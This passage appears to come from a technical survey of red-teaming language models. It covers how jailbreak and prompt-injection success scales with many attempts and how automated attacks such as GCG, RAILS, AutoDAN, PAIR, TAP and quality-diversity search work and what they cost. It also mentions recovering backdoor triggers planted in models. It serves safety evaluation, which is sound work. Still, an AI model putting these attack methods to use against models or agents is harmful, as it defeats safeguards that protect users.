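To use the law on real data, Feng and colleagues choose the α and β that make the observed success counts most probable. They then start from the measured success rate at M draws and use α only to extend it:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@M) × (M/N)ᵅ

Across 12 combinations of three attacks, two targets and two judges, the Beta method predicted ASR@1000 from 100 draws per behaviour with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. The average error was 12.04 points for a baseline that treated each behaviour's observed success rate as its true rate. (The introduction to the February 2026 version gives 1.25, but the abstract and the 12 individual results agree on 1.66.) Most of the baseline's error probably comes from behaviours with no successes in 100 draws, which it assumes are impossible to elicit. The Beta method's largest error was 6 points, on GPT-4.1-mini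 with random character changes, where it predicted 82.5% and the true figure was 88.6%.

The method also seems to work with fewer behaviours. Cutting the set from 159 to 80 raised the average error from 1.7 to 2.1 points, and cutting it to 40 raised it to 2.9. A tester can also run the formula backwards to ask how many attempts it takes to reach a given ASR. For random character changes against Llama-3.1-8B, it predicted from 200 draws that 95% would take 466 attempts, and the true number was 484. A smaller α means slower growth and therefore a larger number of attempts. (One passage in the study has this the wrong way round.)

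Differences in α explain why the ranking of two attacks can reverse as N grows. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a model trained to write adversarial suffixes had a higher ASR@1 than random character changes. By 15 attempts, the random changes had the higher ASR, and at 1,000 attempts they reached 93%, compared with 75% for the trained model.

### Does the exponent stay fixed?

The Beta law implies a fixed exponent at large N. *Escaping Alignment* disputes this, using 10,000 attempts per request on two small Qwen2.5 models. The attempts mostly added random noise to the model's numerical representation of the prompt instead of changing the text. The measured exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 at hundreds of attempts, with no sign of settling. The paper proposes that success rates are roughly log-normal, meaning their logarithms roughly follow a bell curve. That distribution has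 fewer extremely hard behaviours than a Beta distribution, so success keeps accelerating relative to a power law.

The log-normal law also forecast more accurately. When both laws were fitted on up to 100 altered prompts per request and extrapolated to 10,000, the log-normal law's estimate of the surviving share was typically off by a factor of about 1.2, while the Beta law's was off by a factor of 1.7 on one model and 2 on the other. However, the log-normal fit used 300 answers to each altered prompt, or 30,000 answers per request, which is more than the 10,000 attempts it was forecasting. These forecasts are good evidence about the shape of the curve, but they don't yet show that a small budget is enough to fit it.

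At very large N, any finite test set produces a misleading drop. In the example with three groups, the share remaining falls from 12% at 1,000 attempts to 0.0015% at 10,000, because by then only the hardest group is left and the set contains nothing harder. *Escaping Alignment* finds the same pattern in real data, where the curve becomes exponential once the hardest request in the set dominates. This change comes later in larger sets, so it mostly reflects the size of the test set.

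The evidence supports forecasting about ten times beyond the measured number of attempts. A forecast 100 times beyond it depends on behaviours that rarely succeed even once in the sample. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, the Beta law gives 12% of behaviours a success rate below 1 in 1,000, and 100 draws on any one of these have at least a 90% chance of producing no success. If those behaviours were impossible to elicit, ASR would never exceed 88%, however large N became, whereas the Beta law predicts 96% at N = 10,000. Feng and colleagues offer a version of their law that includes a share of unbreakable behaviours, but someone still has to estimate that share.

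Dropping the behaviours with no successes is worse. In *Escaping Alignment*, leaving out the requests that were too hard to fit individually would have raised the estimated typical success rate per attempt on Llama-3.1-8B from about 6% to 13%. *Escaping Alignment* keeps them in the fit as cases where the rate is known only to be low.

### Forecasting the worst of many queries

A developer who has seen no failures in 1,000 test queries may instead want to know whether any of the next 100,000 will produce one. The answer depends on the few queries most likely to produce a failure, whereas ASR@N at large N depends on the hardest behaviours.

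*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts by measuring each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer shows the behaviour being tested for. This probability can be far too small to observe by sampling, but a tester with access to output probabilities can compute the probability of one specific forbidden answer with a single loss evaluation.

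One extrapolation method converts each query's probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and takes the ten highest scores. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls linearly with the score near the top. The method fits a line to these ten points and extends it to higher scores.

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore multiplies log p for the worst query by a constant factor. Suppose the threshold for the top 1% of queries is p = 10⁻⁶ and for the top 0.1% it is 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, and two more such steps give 10⁻²·⁷ for the top 0.01% and 10⁻¹·⁸ for the top 0.001%. The worst query in 100,000 would then have about a 1.7% chance of producing the forbidden answer on each try, even though the 1,000 test queries probably produced none.

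The main test used queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances on four Claude models. It used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the probability for the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. It was too low, usually the worse error in safety testing, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted one curve to all the scores.

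Queries that each rarely cause a failure can add up to a large combined risk. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk, and their forecasts from 1,000 queries were off by an average factor of about 20 (10¹·³).

Scoring one fixed sentence misses answers that give the same information in other words. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 answers per query and looked for a keyword anywhere in them. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query's probability of producing the keyword would exceed 50%. This method needs some answers that contain the keyword, so when fewer than ten queries had produced any, the researchers increased the sample to 500 answers per query.

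These forecasts assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and the tests went at most three orders of magnitude beyond the sample. The line is fitted to ten points, so it can also shift noticeably from one test set to another.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates a small failure probability by deliberately searching where failures are common and then correcting for having done so. Let p(x) be the probability of input x under the distribution the tester cares about, q(x) its probability under a second distribution called the proposal, and F(x) equal to 1 if x causes a failure and 0 otherwise. Then

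P(failure) = Σ p(x) F(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × F(x)

The tester draws inputs from q and averages p(x)/q(x) over all the draws, counting zero for each input that doesn't cause a failure. Suppose failures have a total probability of 10⁻⁸ under p but turn up in 1% of draws from q, and p(x)/q(x) is 10⁻⁶ for every failure. In 10,000 draws, the tester should see about 100 failures. The estimate is then 100 × 10⁻⁶/10,000 = 10⁻⁸, a probability that would have taken billions of draws from p to measure.

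Gradients can help to choose q without biasing the estimate. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) describes two ways to do this when estimating the probability that a model's most likely next token is a given target token. The first treats each input position separately and raises the probability of tokens that, according to the gradients, push the model towards the target.

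The second adapts GCG into a random walk. At each step, it picks a position and uses the gradient there to propose a replacement token. It then accepts or rejects the proposal by a rule that makes the walk visit each input x in proportion to p(x) × exp(s(x)/T). Here s(x) is the model's raw score for the target token, and T controls how strongly the walk favours high scores.

The estimate stays valid because the gradients affect only which inputs are drawn, and the weights correct for this. Standard GCG keeps the best candidate at each step and doesn't track how likely it was to reach a given input, so it can find a failure but provides no ratio p(x)/q(x) to weight that failure in a probability estimate. A valid proposal must also be able to produce every failure-causing input that has nonzero probability under p, or the estimate will leave some of them out.

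Wu and Hilton tested methods for estimating the probability of rare outputs on transformers with one, two and four layers, using target outputs with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method had 65,536 model calls, and they calculated the true probabilities from about 4.3 billion random samples. Importance sampling did better than the alternatives they tried, which fit a distribution to the model's internal values and extend its tail. But if importance sampling never finds an input that causes the output, its estimate is zero.

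*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that this happens often with the rarest outputs, and instead uses multilevel splitting, which breaks one rare event into a chain of common ones. The method starts with a population of the model's internal states, keeps those closest to producing the target output, copies and perturbs them, and repeats. If nine stages each keep 10% of the population, the estimated probability is 0.1⁹, or 10⁻⁹.

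Splitting had less bias than the best earlier method on the one-layer and four-layer models, and the two methods were nearly tied on the two-layer model. The earlier method tends to overestimate, so it can still be the better choice if underestimates count as much worse than overestimates. A weakness of splitting is that it explores a fitted approximation of the model's internal states, which real inputs may not follow in the tail.

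Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply importance sampling to ordinary chat models to estimate how often a model's random answers to a fixed prompt are harmful. They sample answers from a proposal distribution based on the same model, with a vector added to its internal activations to make refusals less likely. They weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the proposal. They also mix some of the original model's probabilities into the proposal so that it can produce every answer the original could.

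On harmful requests, 1,000 weighted samples generally matched the results of 10,000 ordinary ones. The overall reported reduction in samples is 10- to 20-fold, but the reduction in FLOPs is smaller because both versions of the model have to score each answer. The method also requires access to the model's weights.

Some of the estimates are as low as 5 × 10⁻¹², far too low for 10,000 samples to confirm. The comparison also left out every request for which the ordinary samples contained no harmful answer. The method is therefore well tested down to about 1 in 10,000, and its smaller estimates are much less certain.

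### Where extrapolation breaks

The forecasts in this section all assume more draws from the same distribution, but a small change to the distribution can matter more than a large change in the number of draws. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests without trying to defeat the target's safeguards, and the chance of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, an open model, it rose from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 0.15%. Hughes and colleagues found that adding a long prefix of examples to each request cut the number of attempts needed to reach a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from about 6,000 to 274. A forecast based on the plain requests would have overestimated the attempts needed by an attacker who used the prefix by a factor of more than 20.

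Extrapolation is hardest when the sample contains no successes. The power law can't be fitted, because log(0) is undefined. The maximum-likelihood fit of the Beta law sets every success rate to zero, so it predicts an ASR of 0% at any N. Borrowing α from another model doesn't help, because there is no way to tell from the sample which value is right. With ASR@100 = 0, the formula that extends a measured rate predicts an ASR of 60% at 1,000 attempts if α = 0.4, but 2% if α = 0.01.

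A target that never fails on a certain behaviour is hard to distinguish in 100 draws from one that fails on 1 attempt in 10,000, because the second shows no failures 99% of the time. Over 100,000 attempts, however, the second would almost certainly fail at least once. The 100 draws do support an upper confidence bound on the failure rate, but forecasting failures over more attempts requires either an observed failure or a graded measurement, such as output probabilities, that shows how close the target came to failing.

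A small sample can miss many of the requests that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. Angell and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on 313 harmful requests. Its most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of them, but when they sampled 10,000 random answers per request, at least one was harmful for 74%.

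## How do evolutionary and local search use feedback without gradients?

Unlike random sampling, a search that scores each input can build on inputs that partly work. Suppose a 25-token suffix causes a failure only when five particular positions each hold a suitable token, and 1% of the vocabulary is suitable at each. A random suffix causes the failure about once in 10¹⁰ draws. If the score rises each time one more of those positions is right, a search that changes one random token at a time and keeps every improvement needs about 5,700 tries on average.

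This advantage disappears with a yes-or-no verdict, which stays the same until all five positions are right. Even with a graded score, the search can get stuck at a local optimum, where no single change helps but two changes together would.

### Random local search over tokens

Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, put each harmful request into a long handwritten template and add a suffix of 25 tokens. The search then repeats three operations:

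1. Pick a random position in the suffix and replace a few neighbouring tokens with random ones. A preset schedule determines how many.
2. Measure the log-probability that the target's answer begins with one chosen word of agreement.
3. Keep the new suffix if this is higher than the best value so far. Otherwise, go back to the old one.

Each step takes one loss evaluation, and a run has up to 10,000 steps. On a hosted model a step is one query, and the 20 log-probabilities per token that OpenAI returned at the time were enough to run the search. Claude models returned no log-probabilities, so the researchers ran the search on GPT-4 and sent the resulting suffixes to Claude. The suffixes worked on 96% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on none to Claude 3 Opus.

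Scores from a hosted model can be noisy. When Andriushchenko and colleagues sent GPT-4 Turbo the same query 1,000 times, at temperature 0 with a fixed seed, the log-probabilities varied. A score that is too high by chance can make the search keep a worse suffix and then reject real improvements. The researchers found that the noise made the search less effective, though it still largely succeeded.

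A longer suffix gives the search more tokens to change, but it doesn't always work better. With 1,000 steps on Gemma-7B, 25 tokens worked better than 5 or 60. Very long suffixes often led the model to answer an unrelated request.

### RAILS

Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026), in *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*, do not use the template. At each step, their algorithm, RAILS, scores 1,024 random variants of the current suffix and moves to the best one, even if it is worse than the current suffix, so the search can escape a local optimum. A run of 400 to 600 steps takes 410,000 to 614,000 loss evaluations.

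RAILS also changes the loss. The ordinary token-forcing loss can fall because later words of the chosen string have become more likely, even though the model would still open with a refusal. RAILS adds a large fixed penalty for every token after the model's first mistake, so the search has to get the opening right first.

RAILS stores every suffix it scores. At the end of a run, it takes 100 of them, half with the lowest losses and half from random points in the run. The model answers the request with each suffix appended, and up to 20 suffixes go into the final test based on a judge's verdicts.

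This last stage seems to provide most of the benefit. With 250,000 loss evaluations on Llama-2-7B, the search alone succeeded on 42% of behaviours, about the same as GCG. The full method reached 80%, or 78% when it could submit only one suffix. Without the new loss, it still reached 77%. Generating and judging 100 answers takes little compute compared with 250,000 loss evaluations, so a tester who reads only the lowest-loss result may miss failures that the search has already found.

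Since RAILS needs no gradients, it can optimize one suffix against several models with different vocabularies. The best of several combinations of source models produced suffixes with a reported success rate of 22.0% on GPT-4 Turbo. The combination described in the paper's main text reached 12.2%, less than the 14.6% for suffixes optimized on Llama-2 alone.

### Genetic algorithms

A genetic algorithm is an evolutionary search that combines parts of different inputs. *AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) starts from a handwritten jailbreak prompt and has GPT-4 write variants of it. It scores each variant by its token-forcing loss and keeps the best tenth unchanged. It draws parents for the remaining places at random, with probability proportional to e^(−loss), so a prompt whose loss is lower by 1 is 2.7 times as likely to become a parent.

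Next, each pair of parent prompts has a 50% chance of crossover, in which they exchange sentences at up to five break points. Each resulting prompt then has a 1% chance of mutation, in which GPT-4 rewrites it. The full version of AutoDAN also searches over individual words. It gives each word the average score of the prompts that contain it and uses high-scoring words to replace their near-synonyms elsewhere.

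*CRaFT* (2026) ran AutoDAN with a population of 16 for 100 steps, or about 1,600 scored prompts. That is far fewer than either token search uses, but AutoDAN still requires output probabilities.

*Open Sesame! Universal Black-Box Jailbreaking of Large Language Models* (Lapid, Langberg and Sipper, 2023) describes an evolutionary search that needs only the model's text output. It converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures how close it is to the embedding of an agreeable opening. The population consists of random token strings. To choose each parent, the algorithm picks two strings at random and keeps the better one. It then splices pairs of parents together and replaces a few tokens at random.

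One study used evolutionary search to look for a single suffix that would work on any request, so it scored each candidate on 50 requests. With a population of 10 and 100 generations, this takes 10 × 50 × 100 = 50,000 queries. A population of 30 takes 150,000.

The evolved suffixes succeeded on about 95% of new requests to Vicuna-7B and 98% to Llama-2-7B. However, an answer counted as a success if it began with the chosen opening and contained no stock refusal. The search had been rewarding that same opening, so these rates are weak evidence that the answers were harmful.

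### Quality-diversity archives

A genetic algorithm can fill its population with near-copies of one good prompt. Quality-diversity search prevents this by keeping the best input in each cell of a grid, called the archive. *Rainbow Teaming* (2024) applies this method to prompts, with grid dimensions such as risk category and attack style.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a search in which each iteration picks a stored prompt and a cell to aim for, such as fraud through role-play. A language model called the mutator rewrites the prompt to fit that cell, and the target model answers it. A judge model assesses the answer, and the cell keeps the new prompt or the old one, whichever does better.

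Each prompt is compared only with others in its own cell, so a mediocre prompt in a difficult category survives even when prompts in other cells are stronger. It can also become the parent of a better prompt, since a prompt that works for one kind of crime may need only small changes to work for another.

*Rainbow Teaming* reports hundreds of effective prompts and success rates above 90% on every model tested, including Llama 2 and Llama 3. The search chooses its own requests within each category, so these rates aren't comparable with attack success rates on a fixed list of behaviours.

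### Attacker models as mutation

Most random token changes produce nonsense, but a language model can change a prompt while keeping it readable, and it can respond to what the target wrote. In PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), an attacker model reads the target's last answer and a judge's score, then writes a new prompt, which makes PAIR a local search with a learned mutation operator. TAP keeps several prompts at once, has the attacker write variations of each, and drops the weakest. This amounts to evolutionary search with selection and mutation but no crossover.

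The methods differ greatly in what they need from the target and in what each step costs:

| Method | Feedback from the target | Cost of one step |
|---|---|---|
| Random local search | Log-probability of one token | 1 loss evaluation |
| RAILS | Log-probabilities of a whole string | 1,024 loss evaluations |
| AutoDAN | Log-probability of a whole string | 1 loss evaluation per prompt in the population |
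| Genetic search by Lapid and colleagues | Text | 500 to 1,500 queries |
| Quality-diversity search | Text, assessed by a judge | 1 query, 1 mutator call and 1 judge call |
| PAIR | Text, scored by a judge | 1 query, 1 attacker call and 1 judge call |

When the operator is a learned model, the result depends heavily on which model does the rewriting. In *Jailbreak-Zero*, Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) gave two attacker models the same PAIR instructions. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemma-3 27B succeeded on 96.5% of behaviours and the older Vicuna-13B on 33.0%. Replacing PAIR's instructions with their own changed these figures by less than three percentage points. A low success rate may therefore be due as much to a weak attacker as to a safe target.

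For each behaviour, Jailbreak-Zero's attacker writes 1,000 prompts independently and doesn't refine them. Two small open models stand in for the target and answer each prompt five times, a judge scores the answers, and only the 30 best prompts go to the real target.

With the same attacker model and an equal number of attacker queries, this method succeeded on 92.0% of behaviours against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 28.0% for PAIR and 37.5% for AutoDAN-Turbo, which also refines prompts iteratively. Against GPT-4o, it succeeded on 98.0%, compared with 56.5% for PAIR and 91.0% for AutoDAN-Turbo. But this comparison doesn't count the computation used for screening. In the standard setup, screening 1,000 prompts requires generating and judging 10,000 answers from the stand-in models. The result is good evidence for screening many prompts when small models can do it with little computation,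 but it doesn't show which method performs best when all computation is counted.

### How much of the success comes from the starting point?

Many of these searches start from text a person wrote, and that text can account for much of their success. Andriushchenko and colleagues report results on 50 requests with and without the search. They also tried "self-transfer," which starts the search from a suffix that already worked on an easier request.

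| Target and template | Template alone | With search | With search and self-transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, standard | 100% | – | – |
| Gemma-7B, standard | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| Llama-2-7B, standard | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B, standard | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, standard | 0% | – | – |
| GPT-4o, custom | 72% | – | 100% |
| R2D2, standard | 8% | – | 12% |
| R2D2, with a worked example | 90% | 100% | – |

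On Llama-3-8B, the template failed on every request until the search added a suffix. On R2D2, a model trained to resist GCG, searching with the standard template barely helped, but a different template succeeded on 90% of requests without any search. A tester who had tried only the standard template would have concluded that R2D2 was nearly immune to this kind of search.

The researchers in effect did a local search by hand when they built the standard template one rule at a time, using the log-probability on GPT-3.5 Turbo to see which rules helped.

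A good starting point can also save much computation. On Llama-3-8B, most requests took fewer than 200 loss evaluations with the template and self-transfer. RAILS, starting from random tokens, averaged 61 steps, or about 62,000 evaluations, to reach its first success. The 300-fold difference is only a rough guide because the requests and judges differed and the 200 excludes the search for the first suffix.

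Liu and colleagues separated the effect of the seed prompt from that of the search more fully, testing Llama-2-7B on 520 requests and checking responses for refusal phrases. The handwritten seed prompt alone succeeded on 2.3% of requests. A genetic search without it reached 27.3%, and one that started from it reached 41.5%. Adding rewrites by GPT-4 raised this to 56.2%, and adding a search over words raised it to 60.8%. Even the version without the handwritten prompt began with an instruction to answer every query, so it had some human help.

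GPT-4's rewrites may also help mostly by giving the search a better starting point. With a population of 16 and a 1% mutation rate, a full run would include only about 14 mutations. But GPT-4 also writes the initial variants, and when the researchers used variants made by simple synonym swaps instead, in a test on 100 requests, the success rate fell from 51% to 33%.

These ablations lack a useful comparison with random variations of the seed, given as many tries as the search had. The handwritten prompt was tested in only one version per request, while the genetic search could test many, so some of the improvement credited to selection and crossover may come from repeated attempts.

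The target's setup also affects the results. Liu and colleagues tested AutoDAN on Llama-2 without a system prompt, and acknowledge that AutoDAN does poorly when the model has a strong one. In results that Nurlanov and colleagues collected from other studies, AutoDAN succeeded on only 2.4% of behaviours on Llama-2. The setup can also give the search a human starting point. Lapid and colleagues began with random suffixes, but they also instructed the target to open with a set phrase of agreement if it knew the answer, a trick borrowed from handwritten jailbreaks.

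Prior knowledge can also narrow the search, not just start it. In a 2024 competition, entrants had to find a secret trigger that the organisers had planted in each of five models. Andriushchenko and colleagues compared the models' weights to see which tokens had changed most in training. For four of the models, this cut the candidates from 32,001 tokens to between 33 and 62. Local search over the remaining tokens won the competition. On the fifth model, where 480 candidates remained, it found a trigger only about half as strong as the real one by the competition's score.

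### What does an empty cell mean?

Suppose an archive has 100 cells and the search ends with failures in 70 of them. (The tester should count only cells whose stored prompt caused a failure, because an archive can also hold the best of several unsuccessful prompts.) The search made 2,000 attempts, 20 for each cell. Two very different targets could produce this result:

- **Target A** fails on 20% of attempts in 71 cells and never fails in the other 29. Twenty attempts miss a 20% failure rate only about 1% of the time, so the search fills about 70 cells.
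- **Target B** can fail in every cell, on 20% of attempts in 64 cells and on 1% in the other 36. The search fills about 63 cells in the easier group and 7 in the harder one, which again makes 70.

Nearly all the empty cells are safe in Target A, and none are safe in Target B. The tester can distinguish the two targets by aiming another 300 attempts at each of the 30 empty cells, for 9,000 more queries. Target B would then fail in nearly all 30 cells, and Target A in about one.

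This calculation assumes independent attempts. In a real archive, the mutator rewrites stored prompts that may all share the same trick. It may also refuse to write about some topics, or produce prompts that don't fit the cell. The tester therefore needs to record how many suitable prompts the search tried in each cell.

*Jailbreak-Zero* contains an example of empty cells that were not safe. Its grid has 14 risk categories, from violent crime to election misinformation. A category counts as covered if more than 10% of the attacker's prompts succeed after near-duplicates are removed. A prompt succeeds only if the judge labels all five of the target's answers unsafe.

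Against Llama-3.1-8B, the original attacker covered 9 of the 14 categories. After Hu and colleagues trained it on prompts that had worked in those nine, it covered 13. The target had not changed, so it was already vulnerable in at least four of the five categories that the original attacker had missed. Hu and colleagues point out that higher coverage can mean either a better search or a less safe target.

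Under the 10% threshold, a category in which 9% of prompts succeed counts as uncovered, even though 10,000 prompts would include 900 successes. In an archive, a single success fills a cell, so coverage figures from the two methods aren't comparable.

Coverage can rise while the search becomes narrower. Jailbreak-Zero measures diversity by grouping up to 1,000 successful prompts per category into topics. Training raised the average success rate from 21.1% to 56.2% but reduced the number of topics per category from 196 to 182. Removing similar prompts from the training data raised the number of topics to 346, with a success rate of 52.5% and 12 categories covered. The topic count depends on a clustering setting, but the attacker trained for diversity had more topics at every setting tested.

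### Results on newer models

Most of these results, including those from the 2026 RAILS study, come from tests on models released in 2023 and 2024. Researchers have continued to develop both evolutionary approaches. *GAS-Leak-LLM* (2026) uses genetic suffix search, and *RainbowPlus* (2025) uses quality-diversity search.

Hu and colleagues tested newer targets, but with independent sampling and screening instead of evolution. Their method succeeded on 70.5% of behaviours on Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 64.0% on a preview of Gemini 3 Pro, both since superseded. On GPT-5, it succeeded on 23.0% with minimal reasoning and 14.0% with low reasoning. At medium reasoning, the service rejected most prompts with an error before the model answered. An evolutionary search would struggle there, as it would with a yes-or-no judge, because every rejected prompt would get the same score.

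## How does gradient-guided token search work, and does it win at equal cost?

A search that changes tokens at random uses most of its loss evaluations on changes that don't help. A tester who has the target's weights can first compute a gradient to estimate roughly how every possible replacement would change the loss, and then measure only the promising ones. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard method for this, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). *Claudini* counts more than 30 descendants of GCG.

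### One step of GCG

Before a model processes a token, it looks up the token's embedding in a table, an operation that has no derivative. *ADAPT* (2026) explains that the look-up gives the same result as multiplying the table by a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the chosen token's place and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. Because the multiplication can be differentiated, the tester can calculate how slightly increasing any token's entry at any position would affect the loss.

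Suppose the suffix has 20 positions and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. At the settings that Pandya and colleagues used, each step of GCG has four parts:

1. Compute the loss of the current suffix and differentiate it with respect to the 20 one-hot vectors. This gives 2 million numbers, one for each token at each position.
2. At each position, shortlist the 256 tokens whose numbers predict the largest fall in the loss. This leaves 5,120 possible replacements.
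3. Draw 512 of these at random and measure the true loss of the suffix with each one.
4. Move to the suffix with the lowest measured loss, even if the current suffix was better.

The search uses the gradient only to pick which token replacements to evaluate, then chooses among those by their true loss. A poor gradient therefore wastes evaluations but doesn't make the comparison between candidates less accurate.

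GCG's predecessor, AutoPrompt, computes the same gradients but picks one position at each step and tests replacements only there. Zou and colleagues gave both methods the same number of evaluations per step and tested whether they could make Vicuna produce each of 100 harmful strings exactly. GCG succeeded on 88 and AutoPrompt on 25. Spreading the candidates over all positions therefore made a large difference.

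### What a run costs

A run of 500 steps with 512 evaluations each takes 256,000 loss evaluations. Trying every possible single-token replacement at just one step would take 2 million evaluations, nearly as many as eight full runs.

Computing the loss and its gradient takes one forward and one backward pass, which together use as much compute as three loss evaluations. Scoring the candidates takes 512 loss evaluations. The gradient therefore accounts for about 0.6% of the FLOPs in a step, so two searches given the same number of loss evaluations use nearly the same compute.

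This also limits how much compute a faster way to get the gradient could save. In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) skip the backward pass and predict the gradient from the model's internal state. In an attack that changes the embeddings directly in a single step, this produced over six times as many successes per second on Qwen3-4B, although the success rate fell from 12.6% to 6.8%. In GCG, skipping the backward pass would save only about 0.4% of the FLOPs.

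A good gradient could improve the search a lot, but a blind draw already does well. The best of 512 replacements drawn blindly from 2 million will typically rank about 3,900th, which is in the top 0.2%. If the shortlist held the 5,120 replacements that really are best, the best of 512 drawn from it would typically rank about 10th. The gradient will hardly matter if thousands of different replacements lower the loss by similar amounts, but it could matter a great deal if only a few dozen do.

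For very short inputs, a tester may not need either method. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) builds a prompt backwards, one token at a time, trying every token in the vocabulary at each step. For a one-token prompt this is plain enumeration, so the result is optimal, and for prompts of up to three tokens it generally did better than GCG. With a 100,000-token vocabulary, a three-token prompt takes 300,000 evaluations, slightly more than one GCG run.

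### Why the gradient can mislead

GCG's estimate extends a straight line from the current token to the candidate. If e is the embedding of the current token and v the embedding of the candidate, then

L(v) ≈ L(e) + ∇L(e) · (v − e)

where ∇L(e) is the gradient of the loss at e. The approximation is good for very small moves. But a search over tokens can't make small moves, because it has to jump from one embedding to another with nothing usable in between.

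Suppose each embedding were a single number, x, and the loss were (x − 1)². The current token is at 0, where the loss is 1 and the slope is −2. A straight-line estimate from that slope predicts that switching to a token at 1 would lower the loss by 2, but the loss would actually fall by 1. For a token at 3, the estimate predicts a fall of 6, but the loss would actually rise by 3. GCG would rank the token at 3 first, and the error would show up only if it computed the actual loss for both tokens.

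Real embeddings have thousands of dimensions, which adds another problem. In *TAO-Attack*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that GCG's score combines a move's direction with its length. A move of length 10 at 80 degrees to the downhill direction scores 1.74, while a move of length 1.5 straight downhill scores 1.5. GCG prefers the first, although it is almost entirely sideways and its length makes the straight-line estimate less reliable. TAO-Attack first keeps the tokens whose direction is closest to downhill, then favours longer moves among them.

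*Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (2024) also treats the gradient as a poor estimate of the loss after a token is replaced, which is why GCG has to check its candidates with forward passes.

### Continuous relaxations

A continuous relaxation avoids the jump by letting each position hold a weighted mixture of tokens, such as 70% of one and 30% of another. The weights can change by tiny amounts, so the gradient is accurate and ordinary gradient descent works. Each step needs one forward and one backward pass, with no candidates to score. One GCG step uses as many FLOPs as about 170 relaxation steps.

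A half-and-half mixture of two tokens can have a very low loss even if both tokens have a high loss on their own, so the loss can rise when the tester has to turn the mixture back into text.

In 2023, Zou and colleagues tried two relaxations, GBDA and PEZ, to make Vicuna produce exact strings, and neither succeeded once. The Probe Sampling paper suggests that very large models magnify the difference between a mixture and a real token. Newer methods have done better. ADC starts with dense mixtures and gradually makes them sparse, so less rounding is needed at the end. In *Claudini*'s tests, described below, ADC performed about as well as GCG, and the best algorithms written by AI agents were built on ADC.

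### Gradients against random candidates

The cleanest test of the gradient is to replace GCG's gradient-based shortlist with random tokens and keep everything else the same. Pandya and colleagues did this on 50 examples. Both versions ran for 500 steps with 512 candidates per step, starting from the same random suffix. The goal was to make the target print one chosen word, which the injected text already asked for in plain English. They repeated the test with up to five starting suffixes per example and compared the lowest loss each version reached.

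The differences centred near zero. In the results averaged over the most runs, the gradient version's loss averaged 0.2 lower, with a standard deviation of 2.5 across examples. With 50 examples, the 95% interval runs from about 0.9 lower to 0.5 higher. The test therefore rules out a large average advantage for gradients on this task, but not a modest one. A loss 0.9 lower makes the chosen string about 2.5 times as likely.

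Nurlanov and colleagues got a similar result for jailbreaks. In their equal-budget test on Llama-2-7B, described earlier, the bare random search succeeded on 42 ± 4% of behaviours and GCG on 45 ± 5%.

The RAILS paper's headline comparison, in which the full RAILS method reached 90.2% and GCG 43.9%, is much weaker evidence about gradients than the equal-budget test. The GCG figure comes from earlier studies, and RAILS could submit up to 20 suffixes per behaviour. GCG could also store the suffixes it scores and have a judge check 100 of them, but the equal-budget test didn't include that version.

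*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) repeated the random-candidate test on an AI agent in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where the agent reads emails and files, sends messages and makes payments. A program checks whether the agent has carried out the attacker's instruction. Each search had 800 steps of 256 candidates, or about 205,000 loss evaluations.

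On Qwen3-4B, random candidates succeeded in about 33% of attempts and gradient-chosen ones in about 25%. At least one of four runs succeeded on about 67% of tasks with random candidates and 50% with gradient-chosen ones. The test covered only two of the four AgentDojo settings, with at most 40 combinations of user task and attack, so the eight-point gap could easily be due to chance and doesn't show that gradients make the search worse.

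### Gradients against readable prompts

In the same study, Hofer and colleagues compared GCG with TAP, a tree search led by an attacker model that writes in ordinary language. They ran TAP on all 80 combinations of user task and attack. When each method had to find a single injection that worked across many tasks, TAP succeeded in 45.2% of attempts on Qwen3-4B and GCG in 24.1%. With a separate search for each task, TAP succeeded in 44.6% and GCG in 23.0%.

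TAP was also faster. A search for one task took about 0.6 hours, compared with 1.5 for GCG, and a search across tasks took 2.4 hours, compared with 21.9. But elapsed time doesn't include the computation that GPT-5, TAP's attacker model, used on OpenAI's servers, so the result is useful to someone who can pay for GPT-5 but isn't a comparison at equal FLOPs.

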